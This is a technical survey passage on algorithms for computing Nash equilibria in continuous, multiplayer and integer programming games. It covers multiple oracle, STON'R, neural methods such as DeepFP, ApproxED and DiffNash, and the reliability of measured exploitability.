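This game has no single value for a firm, and playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the firm. In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other. In this game, if each firm produces 7.5 because it expects to be alone in the market, the price falls to 0 and both lose 15.

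Three-player games are not easier to solve when the payoffs add up to zero. We can add a third player who has only one option and receives the negative of the firms' total profit. The payoffs then always add up to zero, but the firms face the same choices as before.

Solving the restricted game also becomes hard. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a finite two-player game is PPAD-complete. A problem in the class PPAD always has a solution, which lies at the end of a path through a graph that may be exponentially large, and researchers believe no algorithm finds it quickly in every case. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) note in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* that finding approximate equilibria is just as hard in this sense.

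### The multiple oracle algorithm

Kroupa and Votroubek extended double oracle to all continuous games. Their multiple oracle algorithm runs the same loop, keeping a store of strategies and computing a best response for every player. Each iteration requires a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which a linear program generally cannot find. The algorithm stops when no player can gain more than ε by switching to their best response.

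This rule compares ε with the largest gain of any player. Double oracle uses the sum of the two players' gains, which is slightly stricter, and also lets a user combine the best mixtures from different iterations. In these games, the gains describe only the current profile. A user can keep the profile with the lowest exploitability so far, but has to keep all of it, because a mixture from one iteration may do badly against a mixture from another.

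The result can depend on which equilibrium of the restricted game the solver returns. Suppose both firms in the example start with 7.5. Each firm's best response is 0, so in the second iteration both can choose between 0 and 7.5. This restricted game has three equilibria. In two of them, one firm produces 7.5 and the other nothing, and the algorithm stops there. In the third, each firm produces 7.5 with probability 11/15, for an average quantity of 5.5. The best response is then 4.75, which raises a firm's expected profit from 0 to about 7.56. If the solver keeps selecting symmetric equilibria, the next best responses are 5.125 and 4.9375, and the run approaches the equilibrium in which both firms produce 5.

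### Why the limits are equilibria

Kroupa and Votroubek prove that for ε > 0 the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations with an ε-equilibrium. If ε = 0 and the algorithm never stops, the weak limit of any weakly convergent subsequence of its profiles is an equilibrium.

The proof applies the double oracle argument to each player separately. At the limit, no stored strategy earns the player more than their current payoff, and no other strategy earns more than the limit of the stored best responses, so the player cannot gain by deviating. The proof does not compare payoffs between players, so it holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed.

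In a zero-sum game, every accumulation point has the same payoff, the value, and the lower and upper bounds both converge to it. In a general game, two subsequences may approach equilibria with different payoffs, but the players' gains still shrink to zero over the whole run. Otherwise, some subsequence would keep a gain above a fixed amount, but part of that subsequence would converge to an equilibrium, where the gains vanish.

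Votroubek points out that the theorem gives another proof of Glicksberg's theorem, since it constructs an equilibrium using only finite games and compactness. The guarantee also covers finite games in which fictitious play fails. In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play cycles forever, but multiple oracle at worst adds all three strategies and solves the full game.

### Experiments

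Kroupa and Votroubek tested the algorithm on a two-player polynomial game from Stein and colleagues that is not zero-sum. After ten iterations, which took less than a quarter of a second, the first player chose -1 with probability 0.558 and 0.11 with probability 0.442, and the second player chose 0.72. This is close to the equilibrium that Stein and colleagues computed. The first player is indifferent between -1 and 0.11 only if the second plays about 0.717, and 0.717 is the second player's best response only if the square of the first player's number averages about 0.559.

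In a later run, Votroubek stopped at an exploitability of 0.001 after eight iterations. The first player mixed over -1, 0.111 and 0.115, and the second over 0.71 and 0.73. The extra points nearly duplicate the true ones, so the output can have a larger support than the equilibrium it approximates.

Another test game has two equilibria that the players do not value equally. Two players choose angles x and y, and earn

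u₁ = cos x - cos(x - y),
u₂ = 1.5 cos(y - π/8) - cos(x - y).

In one game, two players each choose an angle. Each has a favourite direction and wants to be far from the other. Kroupa and Votroubek's program returned the equilibrium at angles 1.41 and -0.33, with payoffs of 0.32 and 1.29. Both players would prefer the equilibrium at -1.06 and 1.01, where the payoffs are about 0.97 and 1.70. Exploitability is zero at every equilibrium, so it can't be used to tell whether a better one exists.

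The largest test with polynomial payoffs used 100 random five-player games with strategies in [-1, 1] and payoffs of degree at most four. The algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.01 in 5.06 iterations and 0.78 seconds on average. However, these are zero-sum network games, in which players interact only in pairs, and Yang Cai and colleagues showed that a linear program solves the finite version. The program chooses a mixture for every player and a number wᵢ at least as large as the payoff of each of player i's options, and minimises the sum of the wᵢ. The constraints are linear because each part of a payoff involves at most one opponent. Each wᵢ is at least what player i earns, and the earnings add up to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ is at least zero, and it equals zero exactly when every player is playing a best response. The PPAD-hardness of general games therefore does not affect this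 test.

Votroubek also ran multiple oracle on the security game with two attackers and two defenders. It took 12 iterations and half a second, while semidefinite programs needed six minutes to recover the strategies. It returned different equilibrium strategies for the defenders, who guard one target at a time instead of dividing their resources.

On 100 finite network games with 20 options per player, the algorithm took 17.69 iterations on average. Each iteration can add one option per player, so by the end the stored sets may have contained almost all the options.

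Kroupa and Votroubek also solved random general-sum quartic games to an exploitability of 0.001. The running time did not depend strongly on the number of players, which they attribute to the small supports of the equilibria. They conclude that harder test games are needed to judge how well the method scales, and they have not yet tested strategies with many coordinates.

Random finite games are also unusually easy to solve. According to Černý and colleagues, the probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of options grows, and random two-player games usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two options. They checked five classes of games from GAMUT, a standard generator of test games, and only one consistently produced games without a nearly exact pure equilibrium.

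Votroubek gives a game in which the method is very slow. Two players choose x and y from [0, 1], and their payoffs are -√|x - y| and -√|x - tan y|. The best responses are x = y and y = arctan x, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. From a start at 1, the responses approach 0 slowly because arctan x is about x - x³/3 when x is small. Reaching an exploitability of 0.001 took 14,424 iterations. Near the equilibrium, exploitability shrinks in proportion to t^(-3/4) after t iterations, so reducing it by a factor of ten would take about 22 times as many iterations. The counting bound for double oracle does not apply because these payoffs are infinitely steep where the square root is zero.

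### Solving the restricted game

With two players, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem. Let v be the payoff of a player's best option, and call v minus the payoff of an option its shortfall. Every probability and every shortfall must be non-negative, and for each option at least one of the two must be zero. The shortfalls are linear in v and the opponent's probabilities, but the requirement that one of the two be zero is not linear, so a linear program is not enough. Kroupa and Votroubek used PATH, a solver for complementarity problems, on the game of Stein and colleagues.

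The classic algorithm for this problem, by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, follows a path that starts at an artificial solution or a known equilibrium. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso point out that this makes it awkward to use inside an oracle method. The algorithm cannot start from the equilibrium of the last restricted game, because that is no longer an equilibrium once new strategies are added.

They instead use Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham's version of support enumeration. The method guesses which options each player uses, then checks whether some probabilities make each player indifferent among those options and leave no better one. For two players, this check is a linear program. The method tries small supports of similar size first and skips options that another option beats against all the opponents' remaining choices. Equilibria found earlier can guide the order of the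 guesses.

With three or more players, the payoffs contain products of several players' probabilities. Gambit, a library of game-theory software, includes several methods for this case. Its logit solver follows a path of approximate equilibria in which players respond more and more sharply to differences in payoff. Kroupa and Votroubek used two others, a global Newton method and a method that repeatedly approximates the game with one that has pairwise payoffs. They report that Gambit's solvers sometimes failed to produce an answer or never finished.

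Votroubek compared the logit solver with a multilinear program that Gurobi solves by branch and bound. The table gives mean times for random two-player games with 20 options per player.

| Method | Zero-sum games | General games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.02 milliseconds | not applicable |
| Multilinear program | 0.6 milliseconds | 810 milliseconds |
| Gambit's logit solver | 160 milliseconds | 180 milliseconds |

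The logit solver finished every game. With 40 options, the multilinear program finished only 59% of the general games within 20 seconds. The multilinear program's advantage is that a user can add conditions, such as requiring the equilibrium to be symmetric or to have the smallest support.

Černý and colleagues solve games with any number of players by assigning each option a product: the probability that the player chooses it, times the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best the player could get. They minimise the largest of these products. Nash's theorem guarantees that the minimum is zero, and any strategies that reach zero form an equilibrium. If the solver stops early at a value w, a player with m options can gain at most mw by changing strategy, because the gain is at most the sum of that player's m products. Their method first finds a good solution with a local solver,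 then runs branch and bound, using that solution's value to discard regions that cannot contain an equilibrium.

Černý and colleagues tested 96 games, the larger of which had six players with five or six options each. Two earlier methods that also guarantee an equilibrium failed to finish within an hour on 77 and 76 of them, while the new method solved all 96. The researchers suggest using it inside oracle methods but leave that for future work. This looks natural because the last restricted equilibrium is a valid starting point for the larger game if we raise each player's v to the payoff of their new best response. The largest product is then at most the largest gain, which shrinks as the run converges. The size of the payoff table remains a limit, since six players with ten stored strategies each have a million possible outcomes.

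### Integer programming games

In an integer programming game, linear constraints define each player's strategies, and some variables must be whole numbers. The two firms play such a game, with a binary variable for whether each firm pays the setup cost. If all variables are bounded whole numbers, the game is finite but often has too many strategies to list. With continuous variables, it is infinite. If the strategy sets are bounded and the payoffs continuous, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Without bounds, an equilibrium may not exist, and Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso prove that deciding whether one does is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems believed to be harder than NP.

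Dropping the whole-number requirement is a standard first step in integer programming, but it gives little information about a game's equilibria. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso give a game with at least two equilibria that are not equilibria of the relaxed game, and another in which the relaxed game has an equilibrium that the original lacks.

The sampled generation method works like multiple oracle, except that it checks the players one at a time and adds only the first profitable deviation it finds. It ends with an exact equilibrium if all variables are whole numbers. If payoffs are Lipschitz, it ends with an ε-equilibrium, by the same counting argument as for double oracle.

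The order in which the method checks the firms can decide which one wins. If both start with 7.5, the firm checked first switches to 0. The other firm then has no reason to change and keeps the whole market.

A modified version searches only for equilibria that use the newest strategy. Suppose the restricted game has a single equilibrium and a player can gain by switching from it to a new strategy x. Every equilibrium of the enlarged game must then use x, because one without x would be the restricted game's single equilibrium, where switching to x is profitable. If the restricted game has several equilibria, the search may fail, in which case the method backtracks to an earlier game. The method never backtracked in the main experiments.

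In the knapsack game, players choose projects within a budget, and a project's payoff depends on who else invests in it. The table shows the results of the modified method on ten random games of each size, with averages over the solved games.

| Players | Projects | Solved within an hour | Average number of restricted games | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 13.7 | 1.6 |
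| 2 | 80 | 9 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 19.4 | 183 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 18.0 | 2.2 |

With 100 projects, a player has up to 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, but the method stored only about ten per player in the games it solved. With ten projects and two players, listing every strategy and then solving the full game took 123 seconds on average and failed in two of ten cases, while the modified method took 0.02 seconds. In the larger games, most of the running time is spent solving the restricted games, and this time is unpredictable. One game with 100 projects took 1,297 seconds with the modified method and 143 seconds with the original, because the two methods found different equilibria along the way.

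Correlated equilibria are easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile at random and tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. The conditions are linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so a linear program solves the restricted game for any number of players. With two players and 100 projects, this version solved all ten games, taking 3.2 seconds on average. In every two-player game, the strategies in the correlated equilibrium also supported a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, but this was true in only 18 of the 30 three-player games.

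Some games have structure that makes the store unnecessary. In a multi-period version of the firms' game, there is a single function that rises whenever any firm increases its own profit by switching strategy, so the function's maximum is a pure equilibrium. Maximising it directly took at most 0.07 seconds on average at every problem size, compared with up to 1.3 seconds for the sampled generation method.

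In a game about kidney exchange, the choice among equilibria can affect how many patients receive transplants. Two countries each select exchanges between incompatible patient-donor pairs, and an international exchange happens only if both select it. If neither country selects any international exchange, neither can gain by proposing one alone, so patients can miss transplants in equilibrium. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso therefore allow only plans to which a country cannot add another exchange, and start their search from the joint plan each country prefers. On 149 test cases, they found pure equilibria that achieved, on average, 89% to 92% of the maximum total benefit, depending on the size of the pool.

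Other methods look for more than one equilibrium. *Integer Programming Games* (2023) describes how Crönert and Minner extend the sampled generation method to list all mixed equilibria when every variable is a whole number. It also covers Dragotto and Scatamacchia's Zero Regrets, which optimises over a game's pure equilibria, for example to find the one with the highest total payoff.

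## Methods that drop the growing store or the exact best response

Fictitious play, double oracle and related methods store more strategies each round, and each new strategy should be the global optimum of a problem that is usually non-convex. Other methods avoid one or both of these difficulties by moving a fixed set of strategies in small steps, or by training neural networks to produce strategies and responses. They usually lack the certified bound on exploitability that a global solver provides.

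### A fixed number of moving strategies

Each player can keep k pure strategies, with a probability on each, and adjust the strategies and probabilities in small steps. Each step moves every strategy in the direction that increases the player's own expected payoff, and shifts probability towards the strategies that earn more than the player's average. Researchers often call the moving strategies particles. A step uses only the payoffs and their slopes at the stored strategies, so the method needs constant memory and no solver.

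In the game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y on [-1, 1], let the maximiser keep one number x, and let the minimiser play 1 with probability b and -1 otherwise. In continuous time, the rules are

rate of change of x = 10b - 4x - 7,
rate of change of b = b(1 - b)(2 - 10x).

Both rates are zero at the equilibrium, x = 0.2 and b = 0.78. Near it, the players spiral inwards and their errors shrink in proportion to e^(-2t). The term -4x, which comes from the curvature of the maximiser's payoff, damps the motion. The payoff xy gives no such term, so two players who follow their slopes circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever.

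The result also depends on the starting points. Suppose both the minimiser's points start at 1. The payoff's slope in y at y = 1 is x - 1, which is negative for every x below 1, so a small move to the left hurts the minimiser. Both points stay at 1, and the maximiser climbs to x = 0.75. The minimiser could gain 5.5 by jumping to -1, but small steps don't lead there. A third point starting at -1 would solve the problem, because probability would flow to it quickly. In many dimensions, however, covering the strategy set with starting points is as impractical as using a grid.

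### First-order equilibria

The pair x = 0.75, y = 1 is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by a small enough move. Some games, such as the guessing game with payoff (x - y)², don't have even a local equilibrium. In that game, the minimiser can gain by moving slightly closer whenever the two numbers differ, and the maximiser can gain by moving slightly away whenever they are equal.

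Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) therefore look for a first-order Nash equilibrium in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*. This is a profile of pure strategies at which no player's payoff has a positive slope in any direction the player can move. If a player chooses from an interval, either the slope is zero, or the player is at an endpoint and the slope points out of the interval.

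If the payoffs are continuously differentiable and the strategy sets are compact and convex, a first-order equilibrium always exists. The proof uses a map that moves each choice along the slope of its player's payoff and projects the result back onto the strategy sets. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and its fixed points are exactly the first-order equilibria.

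If each payoff is concave in the player's own choice, a first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the first-order condition limits only the gain from small deviations. If the slope of a player's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance, the player gains at most Lr²/2 by moving a distance r. In the guessing game, every pair x = y is a first-order equilibrium, including x = y = 0, where the maximiser could gain 1 by moving to an endpoint.

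Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues published the STON'R algorithm in 2023 for two-player zero-sum games. Kosohorská and colleagues observe that its convergence proof does not depend on the game having two players or being zero-sum, so it also covers general games. The algorithm starts with every coordinate at its lowest value. It then satisfies the first-order condition one coordinate at a time, adjusting the earlier coordinates so that their conditions continue to hold.

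In the polynomial game, the path starts at x = y = -1. The maximiser's slope there is -3 and x is already at its lowest value, so the maximiser's condition holds. The minimiser gains by raising y, so y increases while x stays at -1. At y ≈ -0.64 the maximiser's slope reaches zero. From then on x changes too, following x = (5y - 2y²)/4, which keeps that slope at zero. The path ends at x ≈ 0.24 and y ≈ 0.21, where the minimiser's slope is also zero.

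The maximiser's choice, 0.24, is the best response to the minimiser's 0.21. But 0.21 is the minimiser's worst reply to 0.24, because the payoff is a parabola in y that peaks at 0.21. Switching to -1 would lower the payoff from -0.09 to -0.80, so the exploitability is 0.70. The algorithm behaved as its theorem guarantees, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

Kosohorská and colleagues tested seven games on a laptop and reported solving times between 2 and 93 milliseconds. The table lists four of these games and the most a single player can gain by deviating, calculated from the payoff formulas.

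| Game | Point found | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff 2xy² - x² - y | x = 0.394, y = 0.632 | below 0.0001 |
| Two-player example of Stein and colleagues | x = -1, y = -1 | 2.24 |
| Detecting an attacker from three data points | attacker's choice 0.7 | about 0.07 |
| Karlin's game with the Cantor distribution | x = 0, y = 0.497 | 0.06 |

The points in the second and third rows are local equilibria. In Stein and colleagues' example, the multiple oracle algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.001 by letting the first player mix, which STON'R cannot do. The last point is not a local equilibrium, because the minimiser gains by raising y slightly above 1/2.

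For every tolerance, the theorem guarantees an approximate first-order equilibrium after finitely many steps, but it gives no explicit convergence rate. It also assumes that the payoffs are smooth and that the path always has a unique direction. Kosohorská and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to find a starting point for other methods, or testing its output by computing a best response for each player. This test is easier than usual because the opponents' strategies are pure.

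### Learned best responses

DeepFP, an early neural method for these games, keeps the list of past actions from fictitious play but replaces the solver with a neural network (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Fictitious Play for Games with Continuous Action Spaces*). The network turns random noise into actions, so it represents a mixed strategy without a formula for its probabilities.

Training this network requires the slope of the payoff, which the game's rules may not provide, so a second network learns to predict both players' payoffs from their actions. The program uses the slopes of those predictions. In each round, the program draws opposing actions from the list and adjusts the response network to earn more against them. The list still grows, but the work per round can stay the same. If a game has a good specialised solver, such as a mixed-integer program, that solver can replace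 a player's network.

ApproxED, which Martin and Sandholm first released in 2023, drops the list too. Each player has one current strategy, which may be a network that produces random actions. For a profile x and a list of responses y, let φ(x, y) be the sum of the gains if each player i switched alone from xᵢ to yᵢ. The largest value of φ over all y is the sum of the players' best possible gains, so finding an equilibrium means choosing x to minimise it.

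Following the slopes of φ in x and y at the same time can fail. With the payoff x₁x₂, φ equals y₁x₂ - x₁y₂. Then x₁ changes at the rate y₂ and y₂ changes at the rate -x₁, so the point (x₁, y₂) circles the origin. Martin and Sandholm explain that a player has to relearn a good response every time the opponent's strategy changes sign.

They avoid this by training a function that maps the current profile to responses. In the example, suppose the function is y₁ = ax₂ and y₂ = -cx₁, with adjustable numbers a and c. Then

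φ = ax₂² + cx₁².

Raising φ increases a and c as long as x₁ and x₂ are not zero. Once a and c are positive, lowering φ shrinks x₁ and x₂ towards zero, which is the equilibrium. The experiments use a neural network with 32 hidden units instead of this two-parameter function.

Another version keeps ten candidate responses per player. The current strategies improve against the best candidates, and the candidates improve against the current strategies. The method updates all ten candidates, with weights from 1 for the best down to 0.1 for the worst, because the other nine might never become useful if only the best one changed. The candidates resemble double oracle's store, except that they keep changing and their number stays fixed.

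One test game comes from Glicksberg and Gross. Both players choose from [0, 1], and the payoff is

u(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 - xy)/(1 + xy)².

In its only equilibrium, each player's number is at most t with probability (4/π) arctan √t. To check it, substitute x = s². The expected payoff against y becomes

(1 + y) · (4/π) · ∫ (1 - ys²)/(1 + ys²)² ds, with s from 0 to 1.

The integrand is the derivative of s/(1 + ys²), so the integral is 1/(1 + y) and the payoff is 4/π for every y. By symmetry, the same holds for every x. No finite list of strategies can represent this equilibrium exactly, but a network that transforms random noise can approximate its density.

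Martin and Sandholm report that both versions approached this equilibrium faster than earlier gradient methods. In Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles forever, and in a three-player version of matching pennies, both versions converged while the earlier methods diverged. They plot these results as curves averaged over 64 runs and do not tabulate final exploitabilities.

There is no general proof that ApproxED converges. Martin and Sandholm argue in the preprint that a known theorem implies convergence to an equilibrium if exploitability is a convex function of the strategies, the step sizes are suitable and the learned responses are close enough to the best ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is convex in the players' mixed strategies because it is a maximum of linear functions. However, it is generally not convex in the parameters of a network that represents those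 strategies, and nobody has bounded the error of the learned responses.

### Updating a whole distribution

Online mirror descent avoids best responses altogether. In round k, a player changes the density pₖ of their mixed strategy to

pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) · e^(U(a, qₖ)/η) / Z,

where qₖ is the opponent's strategy, η controls the step size, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the multiplicative-weights rule from Online Double Oracle, applied to the whole strategy set instead of a list. It is also what weighted particles approximate when they cover the whole set.

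This method provably converges in continuous zero-sum games when the densities are exact. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and have Lipschitz constant L, each player chooses d numbers from [-1, 1], and both players start with the uniform distribution. Let a* be the action that would have earned a player the most over T rounds.

1. Actions within r of a* start with a total probability of at least (r/2)^d, and each earns at most LrT less than a* over the whole run.
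2. The rule multiplies the density at each action by e raised to its total payoff over η, and then divides by the product of the constants Z. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of each Z is at most the player's own expected payoff in that round over η, plus 1/(8η²).
3. After T rounds, the actions near a* still have a total probability of at most 1. So a* can have earned at most η · d · ln(2/r) + T/(8η) + LrT more than the player did.

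With r = 1/T and the best η, this is at most √(d · ln(2T)/(2T)) + L/T per round. In a zero-sum game, the two players' shortfalls per round add up to the total they could gain by each deviating alone from their average strategies. For ten dimensions, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that total is at most about 0.14. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially.

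The density pₖ is hard to store and sample. DiffNash, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, represents it with a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of 20 steps until an action remains. Training such a model normally requires samples from the distribution it should learn, but no samples from the next density, pₖ₊₁, are available yet. DiffNash therefore draws actions from the current model, adds noise to them, and trains the new model to remove it, weighting each action by e^(U(a, qₖ)/η). With these weights, samples from pₖ are equivalent to samples from pₖ₊₁.

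Estimating U(a, qₖ) requires many opposing actions, and each takes 20 network evaluations to generate, so the program reuses up to 1,024 recent actions per player. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. Diffusion models need a lot of computation to provide these probabilities, so the program estimates the ratio by comparing how well the two models remove the same noise, which takes one new evaluation per action. In a test with firms that compete in 30 markets, reusing actions cut the number of evaluations by about a third.

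DiffNash only partly removes the growing store. The strategy it returns is the average of the models from all 2,000 rounds, so playing it requires the old models or samples from them. The convergence bound does not apply to the program, because the program clips the weights and trains each model only approximately.

### Results for the neural methods

Wang and colleagues compared DiffNash with DeepFP, Neural OMD and DiffFP, giving each method a fixed training budget. Neural OMD uses mirror descent with a network that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution. DiffFP, from 2025, uses a diffusion model inside fictitious play and trains the model on actions shifted along the payoff gradient.

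In the forest game, a defender places guards in a circular forest of radius 1. Each attacker walks from the edge towards the centre, stops at a chosen point, takes all trees within 0.04 of it and leaves the same way. A guard within 0.1 of the path catches the attacker, who loses the trees and incurs a penalty of 4. The other two test games are versions of Blotto with budgets of 1. One is the smoothed game of Adam and colleagues with c = 1/16 and battlefields worth 1 each. Wang and colleagues constructed the other to have a known equilibrium, in which the players randomise over a narrow band of allocations.

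The table gives the measured sum of the players' gains, averaged over five runs.

| Game | DeepFP | Neural OMD | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, 1 guard and 1 attacker | 245.8 | 216.6 | 493.0 | 79.5 |
| Forest 1, 3 of each | 373.3 | 314.5 | 741.3 | 122.1 |
| Forest 2, 1 of each | 330.3 | 313.7 | 357.8 | 264.4 |
| Forest 2, 3 of each | 687.4 | 500.1 | 821.6 | 300.7 |
| Forest 3, 5 of each | 565.7 | 761.1 | 800.9 | 528.2 |
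| Forest 4, 5 of each | 776.6 | 1,140.9 | 822.7 | 622.6 |
| Smoothed Blotto, 6 battlefields | 6.854 | 6.807 | 0.919 | 0.942 |
| Smoothed Blotto, 10 battlefields | 9.525 | 7.233 | 1.506 | 1.724 |
| Band game, 6 battlefields | 0.688 | 0.836 | 1.038 | 0.501 |
| Band game, 10 battlefields | 0.696 | 0.793 | 1.446 | 0.531 |

DiffNash has the lowest average in every forest and in both band games. DiffFP does badly in the forests because moving a guard slightly usually changes no captures, so the slope it follows is zero almost everywhere. Mirror descent needs only the payoffs, not their slopes. Neural OMD and DeepFP tend to collapse onto too few kinds of action, such as a single patch of trees or a thin ring.

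DiffNash's headline improvements are 35.6% for the forest games and 24.7% for Blotto. These figures match the reduction in the sum of gains, totalled over all games of each type, compared with the earlier method that has the lowest total. For Blotto that method is DiffFP, which is the worst of the four methods in the band games. Compared with the best earlier method in each game, DiffNash reduces the sum of gains by an average of about 8% in the four Blotto games. It does slightly worse than DiffFP in both smoothed games, although the confidence intervals overlap.

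The remaining errors are large. In Forest 1 with one guard, the attacker's best response to the defender's strategy earned 96.7. The gap was 79.5, so the attacker's own strategy guarantees about 17. If the search found true best responses, the value of the game lies between 17 and 97. The same calculation for Forest 4 gives a range from 38 to 660.

### How far to trust a measured exploitability

None of these programs had an exact best response to the strategies it was testing, except in games simple enough to solve directly. They measured exploitability in the following ways.

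| Method and game | How the program looks for a deviation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFP | genetic algorithm | may miss the best deviation |
| ApproxED, during training | learned function or ten candidates | may miss the best deviation |
| DiffNash, forest game | evolutionary search with 50 candidates for 20 rounds | may miss the best deviation |
| DiffNash, smoothed Blotto | exact search on a grid with step 1/1024 | small grid error, sampling |
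| DiffNash, band game | about 11,400 candidates, then gradient steps on the best 64 | may miss the best deviation, sampling |
| STON'R | slopes at the current point | large deviations not tested |

A search that misses the best deviation underestimates exploitability, as a local solver can. Martin and Sandholm state this for their own estimate, which never exceeds the true sum of gains. In the forest game with five guards, a defender's deviation has ten coordinates, and the search tries at most 1,000 candidates, fewer than the 1,024 points in a grid with two values per coordinate. The true gaps in the forest table could therefore be considerably larger. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because the search may work better against some strategies than others.

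Sampling causes the opposite error, making exploitability look too high. A program cannot average over every action of a neural strategy, so it tests deviations against a finite sample, and the deviation that earns the most does so partly by chance. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in the band game, where the equilibrium is known. Even the exact equilibrium scored 0.014 with six battlefields and 0.025 with ten. DiffNash scored 0.501 and 0.531, which is too large for sampling error to explain. In the forest game, the program tests the winning deviation again on 1,000 samples, which removes most of this error if the samples are new.

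The figures for smoothed Blotto are the most reliable because the grid's error has a known bound. With six battlefields, rounding an allocation to the grid removes at most 1.5 grid steps in total from the battlefields it rounds down. Each step is worth at most 16/1024, so the best grid allocation earns at most 0.024 less than the true best response to the same sample. Apart from sampling error, the measured gap of 0.942 is therefore at most 0.05 too low.

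Wang and colleagues also ran double oracle on that game, using a grid with step 1/256. After 21 iterations the gap was about 4 · 10⁻¹⁴, with 42 allocations in the support. Since c is a multiple of the grid step, this gap also holds in the full game, as in the runs of Adam and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use double oracle only to compute reference solutions, because most games in many dimensions have no such exact best-response procedure.

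A user who has a global solver can draw a few thousand actions from a trained network and return that list as the strategy. This removes the sampling error, because the list is exactly the strategy being tested. The best-response objective is then a finite sum, and any upper bound the solver finds on its maximum gives a certified upper bound on the list's exploitability.
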